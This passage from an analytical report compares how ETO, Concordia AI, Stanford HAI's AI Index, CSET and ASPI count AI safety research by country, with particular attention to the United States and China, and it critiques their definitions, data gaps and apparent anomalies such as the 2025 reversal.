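| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 42,216 | 2.5% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 57,389 | 1.6% |
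| China | 6,772 | 365% | 459,932 | 1.5% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 186,797 | 1.2% |

China's percentage is near the bottom, though Japan's is almost the same and India's is lower. China's percentage slightly more than doubled between 2019 and 2024, because its safety articles increased much faster than its AI articles overall. The American percentage rose by about a quarter over the same period.

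China's leading institutions are much closer to the American average than China as a whole is, at 1.5%. Safety makes up 4.1% of Tsinghua's AI articles, 4.8% of Tencent's, 4.2% of Baidu's and 3.4% of Alibaba's. The share is lower, at 1.9%, for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has the largest AI output of any organisation in the database. China's low national figure must therefore come largely from the many other institutions that publish AI research but little on safety. The big American companies are still ahead of the Chinese ones, with 7.9% for Google and 7.0% for Microsoft.

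China's share is also below its 25% of AI research in some subjects besides safety. ETO reports that 15% of articles on AI in medicine have Chinese authors and 21% have American ones. In autonomy research, which includes self-driving vehicles, China has 19% and the United States 18%. China's share of safety research is lower than its share in either subject, but these examples make its gap from the AI-wide figure look less unusual.

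### How the press reported the 2024 figures

ETO gave its 2017–2022 findings first to the news outlet Semafor, which reported that safety accounts for only 2% of AI research and took this as a sign that there was more talk about safety than hard data. Semafor called the difference between the United States and China "even starker". Safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, compared with 1% for China.

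The 1% is the share of China's AI research that deals with safety, not China's share of the world's safety articles, which was 12% at the time and the second largest of any country. Rounding also affects comparisons between percentages this small. ETO's published totals for 2017–2022 give about 5.6% for the United States and 1.2% for China, so the American percentage was between four and five times the Chinese one. In the current edition it is about three times.

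Semafor told its readers that ETO had used a broad definition of safety and made judgement calls, and that companies don't publish all their safety work. It also noted that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, advocates AI safety. The article didn't mention the English-language rule or the missing affiliations, although ETO's post warned that both could affect the Chinese figures.

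A month later ETO released its figures for AI research as a whole. OODA Loop, summarising an Axios report on the figures, wrote that China led the United States as a top producer of research in more than half of AI's hottest fields.

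## Concordia AI's hand-picked lists of Chinese frontier safety papers

Unlike ETO, Concordia AI has people choose each paper, and it covers only China. Its list has far fewer papers than ETO counts for China because it includes only frontier AI safety research. The list is also more up to date. Its May 2024 edition included papers from that spring, while ETO's newest figures at the time stopped at 2022.

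Concordia AI has published four editions of its report, in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The number of Chinese papers it finds rose from 6 a month in mid-2023 to nearly 15 a month in early 2024, and apparently to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Chinese researchers are almost certainly publishing more of this work, but the rate of growth is less clear, partly because the definition of "frontier" covers more research as newer and larger models appear, and partly because the 2026 figure is a podcast host's reading of Concordia AI's website.

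### How a paper gets onto the list

For the Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected preprints and papers from between April 2023 and May 2024. Each had to study a frontier model, usually a large model or one for scientific research, and have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors.

In its report, Concordia AI gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models at the time and said GPT-3 fell just short. It classed AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as low-risk narrow systems. A paper on getting Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests would therefore have been in scope, but the same experiment on GPT-3 probably wouldn't have been. Concordia AI also excluded lethal autonomous weapons because it was covering only non-military risks.

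The rule about Chinese authors is vaguer, because the report gives no threshold for a "substantial" contribution. It refers readers to a guide in its database for the full method. The work it features suggests that the rule is applied generously. One paper, on the risks of AI agents in science, came from an international team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The key research groups include ByteDance's US-based team and Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China. A count by company ownership would include ByteDance's team but not Microsoft's laboratory. Concordia AI also features work from Hong Kong.

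Concordia AI then sorted the papers into research directions, using categories adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher.

| Research direction | What it covers | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society | A Tianjin University study of whether a model's values can be controlled across languages |
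| Robustness | Withstanding outside interference | Image attacks on the chatbots Bard and GPT-4V by Tsinghua University and the company RealAI |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks, such as cyberattacks, misuse in science and deepfakes | Work on the misuse of AI in chemistry by Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China |
| Monitoring (evaluations) | Detecting hazardous abilities as they emerge | SALAD-Bench, a Shanghai AI Laboratory test set that covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical harms |
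| Monitoring (interpretability) | Explaining what happens inside a model | A Peking University study that decoded beliefs from a language model's internal activity |

Another heading covers other monitoring research, such as work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

The headings overlap. The report puts work on trojans under monitoring but discusses backdoor attacks, which are much the same thing, under robustness. It places FLAMES, a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark, under evaluations, but alignment would also have been reasonable, because FLAMES tests whether a model's values fit standard harmlessness principles and Chinese values such as harmony. It treats unlearning, or making a trained model forget particular material, as alignment, though some researchers would call it a safeguard against misuse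 and put it with systemic safety.

### Results for 2023 and early 2024

Concordia AI found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before the Spring 2024 report, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that. These averages give a total of about 130 papers (6 × 15 + 7 × 6 = 132). The report's chart of research directions includes a share of 0.7%, which fits this total because one paper rounds to 0.7% of any list of 134 to 153 papers.

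An increase of two and a half times is too large to be chance. If papers appeared independently and at random, counts of about 42 in the earlier period and 90 in the later one would give a 95% range of roughly 1.7 to 3.6 times for the true increase. Papers actually come out in bunches, often around conference deadlines, so the range is wider, but the figures would still be hard to explain if the trend were flat.

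Some of the increase may come from researchers changing the models they study. A team that had worked on the robustness of small language models could switch to Llama 2 after its release in July 2023, keep the same research question, and appear on Concordia AI's list for the first time. Such switches would make the list grow even if the amount of safety research stayed the same.

Better searching could also exaggerate the trend. Concordia AI published its first report in October 2023, near the point where the higher monthly average begins, and its curators may have become better at spotting papers with practice. Suppose they found 60% of the relevant papers from the earlier months and 90% from the later ones. The true monthly number would then have risen from 10 to about 17, a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.5.

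The list also lacks a baseline like the one ETO's data provide. Chinese research on large models was growing overall in 2023 and 2024. Without a count of all those papers, the list can't show whether safety's share of that research rose or safety work merely grew along with the rest.

Alignment was the largest category. It would probably remain so if the definition were broadened to include benchmarks such as FLAMES, but narrowing it to exclude unlearning might change the order. By 2024 the alignment papers covered more than refinements to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. For example, researchers at Fudan University worked on getting AI agents to follow social norms, and Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University worked on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one.

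Concordia AI found little interpretability research, and explains that much of the Chinese work in this area uses models too small to qualify. Interpretability researchers often choose small models because their inner workings are easier to study, so a rule based on model size excludes more papers from this category than from the others. The low figure is a fair measure of Chinese interpretability work on frontier models, but not of Chinese interpretability research in general.

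### From 13 key groups to 11

Concordia AI also names the groups that do most of the research. For each paper, it recorded the last two or three authors as "anchor authors" and assumed that they guided the research, since machine learning papers usually list the head of the laboratory last. A group made the Spring 2024 list if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more frontier safety papers.

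The rule favours groups in which one senior person leads the safety work. A laboratory with one professor who guided three papers qualifies, but a laboratory with three professors who each guided two papers doesn't, even though it has six papers. On a paper with three authors, everyone could also count as an anchor author, including the student who did most of the experiments.

The October 2023 edition listed 13 groups and the Spring 2024 edition listed 11, although the number of papers had risen. Concordia AI attributes the drop to a "much higher bar for inclusion" in the later edition. It removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023 and merged two Tsinghua groups because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the safety work in both. It also added four groups: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, two university laboratories in Beijing and one in Shanghai. The drop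 therefore doesn't show whether the field was growing or shrinking. Concordia AI thinks more Chinese groups had become interested in safety.

Concordia AI judged the quality of the groups by their anchor authors' careers. In six groups, an anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at one of nine leading machine learning conferences. In seven, an anchor author was on a Stanford University list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in each field. Eight of the 11 groups met at least one of these criteria, so five met both. Concordia AI concluded that the groups' future safety research would likely be of high quality.

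That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the awards could be for work on any subject, the researchers reported them themselves, and the citation data ended in 2022, before the first paper on the list came out. A professor can be eminent in machine translation but new to safety. Concordia AI calls the measures incomplete and lagging and encourages readers to judge the papers for themselves. ETO's top-cited share is a better guide in this respect because it is based on citations to the safety articles themselves, but it wouldn't work for a list of new preprints, which haven't had years to collect citations.

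The report mentions one outside judgement of a paper on the list. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, named an unlearning paper by ByteDance's US-based team one of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023.

### The series from 2023 to 2026

The first edition's executive summary, excerpted in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, says Chinese technical safety research has "become more advanced in just the last year". The figure of 6 papers a month around the time of that edition comes from the Spring 2024 report, which goes back to April 2023.

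The available figure for the 2025 edition is around 31 groups that had published "a few papers on AI safety". Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder and chief executive, gave this figure in an interview for *Chinese AI*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the leading cities were Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. In the Spring 2024 edition, the groups were mainly in Beijing and Shanghai.

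A count of groups above a fixed threshold rises faster than the number of papers, so the increase from 11 groups to 31 does not necessarily mean that the field nearly tripled in a year. If 100 senior researchers each guided an average of one frontier safety paper a year, with the papers spread among them at random, about 8 of them would guide three or more in a given year. If the average doubled to two papers a year, about 32 would, four times as many.

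The rule may have changed as well. "A few papers" could be Tse's shorthand for the three-paper rule, or it could describe a looser rule that credits a group with papers by any of its members. And if the 2025 edition counted papers since 2023 instead of over the latest year, groups would have had twice as long to reach three. Until someone checks the rule and the period against the 2024 edition, the 31 groups are best treated as a separate figure.

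Concordia AI released the 2026 edition, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, on 14 July 2026. An interactive companion website lets visitors explore its database of papers and research groups. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, visited China that month and described the website in the episode *Nathan Goes to China*. He took from it that Chinese output had reached "something like 50 to 60 papers per month as of mid twenty twenty six".

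| Period | Papers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Average in the Spring 2024 report |
| About November 2023 to early May 2024 | nearly 15 | Average in the Spring 2024 report |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | Labenz's reading of the companion website |

Labenz said the count started at "just a couple papers a month" in 2023 and grew more than tenfold. The Spring 2024 report gives an average of 6 a month for most of that year, which makes the growth eight- to tenfold. Labenz may have been looking at the first months of 2023, before the period the report covers, or speaking loosely. Or Concordia AI may have since removed some 2023 papers under stricter rules, in which case the new database's counts and the old averages shouldn't be treated as one series.

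Taken at face value, the three figures fit a straight line rather well. Monthly output rose by 9 papers in the roughly six and a half months between the midpoints of the first and second periods, then by about another 40 over the next 28 months or so. In both cases, monthly output grew by about 1.4 papers each month. In percentage terms, growth slowed from a rate that would have multiplied output by more than five in a year to between 65% and 80% a year. Three points, one of them approximate, can't establish the shape of a trend, but they give no sign that growth has been speeding up.

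*China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database. If that share also holds for recent papers, the laboratory now publishes five or six a month, about as many as Concordia AI found a month in all of China in mid-2023.

In its review of 2024, Concordia AI mentioned over 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations in the database. That figure counts tests for AI models over the whole life of the database, not papers per month, so it doesn't belong in this series.

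### A frontier that moves

Any comparison between 2023 and 2026 depends on whether Concordia AI changed its definition of "frontier". Its 2024 examples were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now far behind the most capable models. If it kept them as the minimum standard, nearly any language model that a university laboratory would use in 2026 qualifies, and the category covers almost all safety research on language models. If it raised the standard as models improved, it excluded some papers that would have counted in 2024, and the growth figure is lower than it would be under the 2024 standard.

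Both choices are valid. A fixed standard measures how much safety work uses models above a certain level of ability, while a moving one measures how much uses the best models available at the time. Readers need to know which standard a trend line uses, because the two could give quite different slopes.

Research on robots raises a similar problem. Labenz's examples of recent Chinese safety work include *When Alignment Fails* (November 2025), on attacks against vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and control a robot's movements. The same group published *STRONG-VLA*, on defending against such attacks, in April 2026. These models often build on large language models, so they could count as frontier systems, but a curator who followed the 2024 wording closely might exclude the papers because the models are specialised and have no dangerous scientific use. China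 has a large robotics industry, so the decision could affect a fair number of papers.

The mix of research directions may also have changed. Labenz thinks interpretability is on the rise in China and cites two papers from March 2026, *SafeSeek* and *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*. Two papers are too few to overturn the earlier finding that such work was scarce. The yearly share of interpretability papers in the database would settle the question if the rule on model size stayed the same. Even with an unchanged rule, more interpretability work should meet it as capable models become easier to download and study.

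### Who chooses the papers

Three Concordia AI staff members, Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, wrote the Spring 2024 report. Affiliates and collaborators helped choose the papers, and outside experts suggested improvements to the method. The curators could read Chinese and knew the local laboratories, which must have helped them find papers that a keyword search would miss and decide whether a Chinese group had led the work.

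Concordia AI has a stake in the field and doesn't claim to be neutral. One of its three main areas of work is building up technical AI safety research in China, and it organised what it describes as the country's first fellowship programme in AI safety and alignment. Growth in Chinese safety research reflects well on Concordia AI and supports its case for international cooperation with China. Concordia AI discloses in the report that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says that none of this work was connected with the report and that no government or political group funds it.

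These interests could push borderline decisions towards including a paper. There is no evidence that they did, and the report includes findings that a promoter of the field might have played down. It notes the shortage of interpretability work, drops five groups from its earlier list, and concludes that three Chinese developers that had published details of their safety measures appeared to have done little about frontier risks.

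By the 2025 edition, Concordia AI had also become a research partner of some of the institutions whose papers it counts. It worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory to write a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, and its staff contributed to a technical report that applied the framework to more than 20 models. Publishing a rule for how it treats papers its own staff helped write would remove one obvious doubt about its lists.

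The list is easier to check than most counts because the database names each paper, so readers can identify any that they think isn't about safety or isn't really Chinese. ETO's free overlay offers something similar for OpenAlex records, but a person can read through Concordia's 130 papers much more easily than ETO's 56,000.

Missing papers are harder to detect, since a list of accepted papers doesn't include the ones that the curators rejected or never saw. The Spring 2024 report also gives no figure for how often two curators agreed on a paper. ETO's annotators agreed 75% of the time when applying a broader definition, and deciding what counts as a "substantial contribution" takes at least as much judgement.

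A second team could estimate how many papers are missing from Concordia AI's list by searching independently under the same rules. If it found 100 qualifying papers and 80 of them were on the list, the list would contain about 80% of the total, and 130 listed papers would imply a total of about 160 (130 / 0.8). The estimate would be too low if both teams overlooked the same kinds of papers, such as those from little-known universities. Repeating the search for 2023 and 2026 would show whether better searching accounts for part of the growth.

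### The missing foreign comparison

Concordia AI's averages don't show China's global share, because nobody applied the same rules to the rest of the world. Dividing its 50 to 60 papers a month by ETO's worldwide total would make China's share look tiny, since ETO counts AI safety research more broadly.

Labenz tried to fill the gap by asking Claude and a second AI model how many safety papers the United States, or the English-speaking world, produces. Their answers, which weren't based on a count of papers, ranged from 50 a month to a few hundred. He concluded that American output was several times China's but not ten times, but the range is too wide to support that conclusion. If a few hundred means 300, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 (50 American papers to 60 Chinese) to 6 (300 to 50).

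For a proper comparison, Concordia AI's curators, or people they trained, would need to compile an American list using the same rules on models, topics and contribution. They would have to decide how to count joint papers, which could qualify for both lists under a rule about "substantial" contribution. They would also need to search as hard for American papers as for Chinese ones, which might be difficult for a team in Beijing with contacts in Chinese laboratories.

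Work that never becomes a paper would still be missing, and more of that work is probably American. The Cognitive Revolution and ChinaTalk describe many independent nonprofits in the Western field and few in the Chinese one, which depends on universities and state-backed laboratories. University researchers need publications for their careers, but nonprofits can put their results in blog posts or in reports on their own websites. A curator looking for preprints and conference papers wouldn't count those.

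## Paper counts in yearly AI index reports

Stanford HAI's AI Index, used above as a baseline for AI research in general, also counts responsible AI papers at six conferences. This category includes some topics that ETO mostly leaves out, such as privacy, but the AI Index covers far fewer publication venues.

Its newest figures reverse the order of the two countries. The United States had 788 responsible AI papers in 2024 and China had 322, but in 2025 China had 812 and the United States had 394. A large Chinese increase is believable because Concordia AI's lists were also growing quickly in these years. It is harder to believe that American output halved in a year when the total grew by 19%, and the data show other signs of error.

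### Six conferences and a list of keywords

Four of the conferences, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, cover AI or machine learning in general. The other two are FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, which covers AI, ethics and society.

Reuel explains in *Responsible AI* (2025), her chapter of the 2025 edition, that the AI Index team collected papers from the conferences' websites and selected those containing certain keywords. People then checked the selected papers and sorted them into four categories. The 2026 edition, released on 13 April 2026 according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026), uses the same categories. The paper counts below are from its chapter on the subject, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026).

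| Category | Some of the keywords | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | adversarial attack, cybersecurity, fraud detection, red teaming, safety | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | bias mitigation, discrimination, group fairness, justice | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | auditing, causality, explainable AI, interpretability | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | data protection, differential privacy, machine unlearning | 248 |

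The four categories add up to 1,756, although there were only 1,521 papers, because a paper can belong to more than one.

The keywords don't match the other studies' definitions of safety very well. "Alignment" and "robustness" aren't on the list, so an alignment paper is picked up only if it also uses a listed word such as "safety". "Fraud detection" is on the list, even though using AI to catch credit card fraud isn't about making AI safe. The people checking the papers may have removed many such fraud papers. Machine unlearning is classed as privacy here, whereas Concordia AI treats it as alignment.

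The conferences and published keywords are the same in both editions, but the checking differs. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI had people check only the papers found with the most ambiguous keywords, and a large language model judged the rest from their titles and abstracts. Stanford HAI gives "bias" as an example of an ambiguous keyword, but "bias" doesn't appear on its own in the published list, so the actual search may have been somewhat broader. ETO reports how often its classifier is wrong, but neither edition reports this for its checks.

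The yearly totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in the two editions. The team therefore seems to have applied the new check only to 2025, which makes that year slightly less comparable with the others.

### Totals by year

| Year | All responsible AI papers | Security and safety | Security and safety as a percentage of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 162 | 49% |
| 2020 | 489 | 168 | 34% |
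| 2021 | 644 | 215 | 33% |
| 2022 | 696 | 285 | 41% |
| 2023 | 992 | 276 | 28% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 521 | 41% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 641 | 42% |

Security and safety is the largest category, and Stanford HAI also calls it the fastest growing. It gained the most papers in 2025 (120), but privacy grew faster in percentage terms, by 33% compared with 23%. Security and safety has also had the smallest percentage growth of any category since 2019, reaching about four times its original size, while fairness papers increased eightfold, from 57 to 462.

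Some of the growth comes from conferences accepting more papers. Responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025. If a conference accepts 50% more papers and that percentage stays the same, its responsible AI count rises by 50% without any change in researchers' priorities.

The percentage has moved a good deal from year to year, although Stanford HAI describes it as flat since 2019. Reuel reports that between 2023 and 2024 it fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. At AAAI it fell from about 13% to 8% in 2025, the year the checking method changed.

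### The American and Chinese counts

Stanford HAI publishes separate country figures only for 2024 and 2025. The 2025 edition also gives totals of 3,158 American and 1,100 Chinese papers for 2019 to 2024. Subtracting the 2024 figures gives the totals for 2019 to 2023.

| Period | All papers | US | China | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 3,150 | 2,489 | 832 | 3.0 |
| 2024, as given in the 2025 edition | 1,278 | 669 | 268 | 2.5 |
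| 2024, as given in the 2026 edition | 1,278 | 788 | 322 | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 394 | 812 | 0.5 |

These figures cover all four categories because neither edition splits security and safety papers by country, and the split can't be worked out from the published numbers. In 2025, 880 of the papers weren't on security and safety, so all of China's 812 papers could have been in the other three categories. If each country's share were the same in every category, China would have about 340 security and safety papers and the United States about 170, but there is no evidence that the shares are the same.

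Hong Kong, which Stanford HAI lists separately, had another 98 papers in 2025. Adding them would bring China's total to 910, or fewer if some papers had authors in both places.

### A break in the data in 2024

The country figures are odd even before the reversal. From 2019 to 2023, 79% of the papers were credited to the United States, 26% to China and 13% to the United Kingdom. In the 2025 edition's figures for 2024, those shares had fallen to 52%, 21% and 5%.

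Missing affiliations seem a likelier explanation for all three falling together than fewer joint papers or many more papers from other countries. The British count for 2024 was only 67, compared with an average of 84 a year from 2019 to 2023, when the conferences accepted far fewer responsible AI papers.

The revision in the 2026 edition fits this. Stanford HAI raised the American count for 2024 by 18% and the Chinese count by 20% but left the total at 1,278, which is what would happen if it had found countries for papers that previously had none. The chapter doesn't comment on the change. Stanford HAI may instead have counted papers twice in the revised figures if they belong to two categories, since the category totals for 2024 add up to 15% more than the number of papers.

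Whatever the reason for the revision, it hardly changes the US-to-China ratio for 2024, which is about 2.4 or 2.5 in both editions.

### Did China really overtake the United States in 2025?

Between 2024 and 2025, the total rose by 243 papers. China gained 490 and the United States lost 394, exactly half of its revised 2024 count. Stanford HAI calls the reversal "sharp" but consistent with China's lead in AI publication volume and citations. That lead doesn't explain the timing, because China also published far more AI papers than the United States in 2024, when the United States was well ahead in this count.

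Part of the change is probably real, since other places in the region also gained. Singapore rose from 39 papers in 2024 to 112 in 2025, and Hong Kong from 46 to 98, using the 2025 edition's figures for 2024. If those earlier figures were incomplete, better data explains some of the increase, but an 18% to 20% correction like the one for the United States and China would explain only a small part of it.

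The American decline is much harder to explain. General gaps in the affiliation data probably didn't cause it, because the data for 2025 look more complete than those for 2024. The counts for the ten leading places add up to 1,811, which is 19% more than the number of papers. In the 2025 edition's figures for 2024, the excess was only 4%. Missing affiliations could explain the decline only if they were missing mainly from American papers.

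The new checking method doesn't explain it well either. A language model might accept more papers on adversarial attacks, for example, which could raise China's count if Chinese researchers write many of them. But this wouldn't remove hundreds of American papers.

An accidental swap of the two 2025 counts would explain the figures well. Without the swap, the American count would have risen from 788 to 812 and the Chinese count from 322 to 394. Both would be in line with earlier years, and the American-to-Chinese ratio would be 2.1. There is no direct evidence of a swap, and Stanford HAI discusses the reversal in its text as a real development.

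The 2026 edition's map of totals for 2019 to 2025 offers a partial check, because its highest band ends at 3,900 papers. The American total would be about 3,670 with 394 papers in 2025, but about 4,090 with 812, which is over that limit. So if there was a mix-up, it was probably in the data behind both charts and not just in the labels of one.

The conferences publish their papers, so anyone could test this by looking up who wrote 200 randomly chosen responsible AI papers from 2025. If Stanford HAI is right that 26% have an American author, the share in the sample should be between about 20% and 32%. A share near 50% would mean the published count is wrong. Until someone does this, the 2025 reversal is weak evidence that China has overtaken the United States.

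### What counting by conference includes and leaves out

If only accepted conference papers are counted, a country can't raise its count by posting many weak preprints, because reviewers have judged every paper. The count is also available as soon as the conferences accept the papers, unlike ETO's top-cited measure.

The fixed list of conferences also avoids a problem in ETO's data, whose set of sources changes between editions. However, the American and British figures show that a fixed list doesn't guarantee consistent country data.

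The disadvantage of counting papers from only six conferences is that most research appears elsewhere. The AI Index found 4,428 responsible AI papers for 2019 to 2024, while ETO found about 56,000 safety articles for the same years under its own definition. The AI Index leaves out journals, Chinese-language venues, and preprints that none of the six conferences accepted. It also leaves out conferences on computer security, language processing and computer vision, all of which publish work on attacking and defending AI models. Reuel notes that the privacy figures are probably too low because some papers go to meetings such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

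The AI Index and ETO select research differently. For example, differential privacy adds noise during training so that nobody can identify an individual's data. A NeurIPS paper on this method would count in the AI Index because "differential privacy" is a keyword and NeurIPS is on the list. ETO probably wouldn't count the paper as safety research, since ETO leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning.

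The opposite happens with a 2024 study by Kemmerzell and Schreiner, which Stanford HAI describes later in the same chapter. They trained image classifiers on four sets of facial images and measured how improving one of fairness, privacy, explainability or robustness affected the others. Differential privacy, for instance, improved privacy but made the classifiers less fair, less explainable and less accurate. The study clearly concerns responsible AI, and it should meet ETO's definition of safety too. But the AI Index doesn't count it, because it appeared in the proceedings of KI 2024, which isn't one of the six conferences.

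The two counts can also put the same paper in different years. If researchers post a preprint in 2024 and ICLR accepts it for 2025, ETO's merged record has the earlier date, while the AI Index counts the paper at the 2025 conference. The difference matters most when a country's output is changing quickly.

It is hard to say which country the choice of conferences favours. Leaving out Chinese-language venues lowers China's count. Including FAccT and AIES, which are devoted to fairness and ethics, but no conference devoted to security raises the counts of countries whose researchers concentrate on fairness and ethics. Responsible AI makes up 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES, compared with about 8% at the general conferences.

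The AI Index also doesn't report how many papers of all kinds each country had at the six conferences, which is needed for a fair comparison of these country figures. China's 812 papers are 53% of the responsible AI papers for 2025, about three times its 17.8% share of all AI publications in 2024. The two percentages come from different corpora, so they don't show that Chinese researchers specialise in responsible AI.

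## Think-tank counts of single areas of safety research

Two think tanks have compared countries in single areas of safety research, which neither the AI Index nor ETO's main safety count does. Their results suggest that China's position varies widely by area. China leads in recent counts of research on attacking and defending AI models, but around 2020 it was far behind the United States in interpretability.

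### Three areas of safety research up to 2020

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) compares countries' research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Its robustness category covers both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. In reward learning, a system works out its goal from people's behaviour or feedback, so developers don't have to specify it directly.

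Toner and Acharya worked at CSET, ETO's parent, and used its Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by their citations. Papers on fooling image classifiers, for example, tend to cite the same earlier work and each other. They therefore end up in one cluster even if some of them use unusual terms that a keyword search would miss. The two researchers found the safety clusters in four steps:

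1. They listed keywords for each area, such as "adversarial example", "interpretab\*" (any word that begins this way) and "inverse reinforcement learning".
2. They looked for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. This gave 42 clusters.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and dropped the clusters that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction. This left 13.
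4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, and kept a cluster if at least 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters passed, with 15,197 papers in total.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Main contents | Relevant papers, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | Adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), data poisoning, testing | 79% to 96% |
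| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | Explaining neural networks, extracting decision rules from them | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | Robots learning from people, inferring goals from behaviour | 56% to 81% |

The relevance estimates have a margin of about ten percentage points. The range for reward learning is wide partly because the study gives two figures for one cluster, 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix.

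The United States led in all three areas, but its lead over China varied. In robustness, both countries' output grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, and American papers still clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. In interpretability, the European Union was a close second to the United States, and China was much further behind. In reward learning, the European Union was again second, though its output had grown little in recent years. China was third, after significant growth between 2015 and 2019.

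Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may have encouraged European work on interpretability, because people thought it might oblige companies to explain automated decisions. They don't offer a similar explanation for China's low output.

Missing Chinese-language data probably doesn't explain China's position in this study. CSET's corpus still included CNKI, the Chinese database it later lost access to. The researchers also searched with Chinese translations of their keywords and found no additional clusters. They concluded that Chinese researchers either published this work in English or cited enough English-language papers to appear in the same clusters. But the check was informal and would have missed Chinese papers scattered across other clusters.

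The results for robustness are the most reliable, because nearly all the papers in the largest cluster were about adversarial examples. Reward learning is a looser category. Many of its papers are about robots that copy a human demonstration, which Toner and Acharya call a borderline inclusion. China's growth in reward learning may reflect an interest in robotics more than in safety.

The interpretability figures leave out most work on language models. One cluster of 548 papers included studies of how these models represent language, but the researchers excluded it because they judged only about 16% of its papers relevant. This omission matters more now because much current interpretability research is about language models.

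The study is now mainly of historical interest because CSET rebuilt the Map of Science in August 2021, before the study came out, and the original clusters no longer exist. The paper lists the closest match for each one in the new map, so someone could repeat the comparison approximately.

ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a later search of the map for research on trustworthy AI, in which Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco used keywords from a risk management framework by the US standards agency NIST. They found 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles met their search criteria. The earlier count of eight clusters used a different topic and threshold, so the increase to 18 doesn't measure growth.

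### ASPI's count of adversarial AI papers

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) ranks countries in its Critical Technology Tracker by their share of highly cited papers. One of the tracker's categories is adversarial AI, which covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them. ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025) still includes this category among its 74 technologies.

ASPI's category overlaps with robustness but also includes model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Concordia AI would probably class model extraction as security and leave it out of a safety count.

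ASPI takes its papers from Web of Science and, like ETO, sets its citation cutoff at the top 10% of each year's papers. According to ASPI's *Methodology* (2024), it then divides the credit for each paper equally among the paper's authors, and each author's share among the institutions that author lists. If a paper has five authors, three at Tsinghua, one at Berkeley and one who lists both, China gets 0.7 of the credit and the United States gets 0.3, whereas ETO's whole counting would credit each country with one full paper.

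ASPI's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies* (2023) lists China with 30.9% of the highly cited research on adversarial AI from 2018 to 2022 and the United States with 25.1%. China was behind the three AUKUS countries (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) combined, which had 33.7%.

The same document puts China's share of machine learning as a whole at 33.2% and the United States' at 17.9%. China's share of adversarial AI was 0.93 times its share of machine learning, and the same ratio for the United States was 1.4. China was ahead in both fields, but the United States did relatively better in adversarial AI.

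China's lead amounted to rather few papers. In its August 2024 report, ASPI found 8,409 papers on adversarial AI from 2003 to 2023, of which 977 were highly cited. If the 2023 edition used no more highly cited papers than that, a lead of 5.8 percentage points represented fewer than 60 papers. A modest change in the search terms could have altered the lead noticeably. Outsiders can't test this, because ASPI keeps the terms secret to stop countries and organisations from manipulating later editions.

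The count also includes little research in Chinese. Papers in English make up 98.4% of ASPI's dataset and 99.97% of its highly cited papers. ASPI accepts that this probably favours countries where more researchers have good English, which would make China's share too low.

### What the newer editions add

ASPI now offers the tracker's country rankings as a premium service, so the 2018–2022 shares are hard to update. ASPI's published summaries still allow a partial update.

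*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on the 2026 update in ASPI's online magazine, The Strategist, ranks China first in 69 of the 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025. It also reports that China's share of highly cited research has risen in all 74. China therefore probably still leads in adversarial AI.

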